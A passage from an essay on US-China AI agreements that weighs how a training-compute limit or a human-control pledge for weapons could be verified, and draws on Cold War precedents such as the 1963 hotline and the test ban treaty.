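0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 200 = 4

and prefers the agreement. Much of the dispute over a slowdown is about what to put in place of that 15%.

Even governments that want an agreement need a way to check that the other side is complying. Suppose they limit training to 10²⁷ operations. To reach the limit in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity. At one kilowatt per chip, they would draw about 290 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or anyone who can see electricity data. But the developer might divide the work among ten sites of 29 megawatts each, which would look much like ordinary data centres. If better methods later cut the necessary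 computation to a tenth, one such site would be enough. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips or their records, which both governments regard as secret.

A promise to keep people in charge of weapons is even harder to verify. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or act without it, depending on its software, which an army can change in minutes. Governments can count missiles using satellite images, but the images don't show whether a person approved a strike.

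Distrust makes each of these problems worse. The US Commerce Department announced its licence rule for chips in overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said before the September visit that the United States wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. If Chinese officials share that view, they may treat an American proposal for inspections as a way to spy on them or slow them down. American officials who regard Chinese models as dangerous may suspect the same of a Chinese proposal.

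### What rivals have agreed before

Rivals can agree on a narrow danger that threatens both without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. This is a close model for the AI channel, and neither country had to give up a weapon.

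Agreements on limits depended largely on what each side could check. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

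These cases support the incident channel more than a limit on development. The channel can work without inspectors because a serious accident abroad is hard to conceal. A limit on training resembles the ban on underground tests, which had to wait for an acceptable method of inspection. Governments could prepare for such a limit by developing ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without revealing the model it is training.
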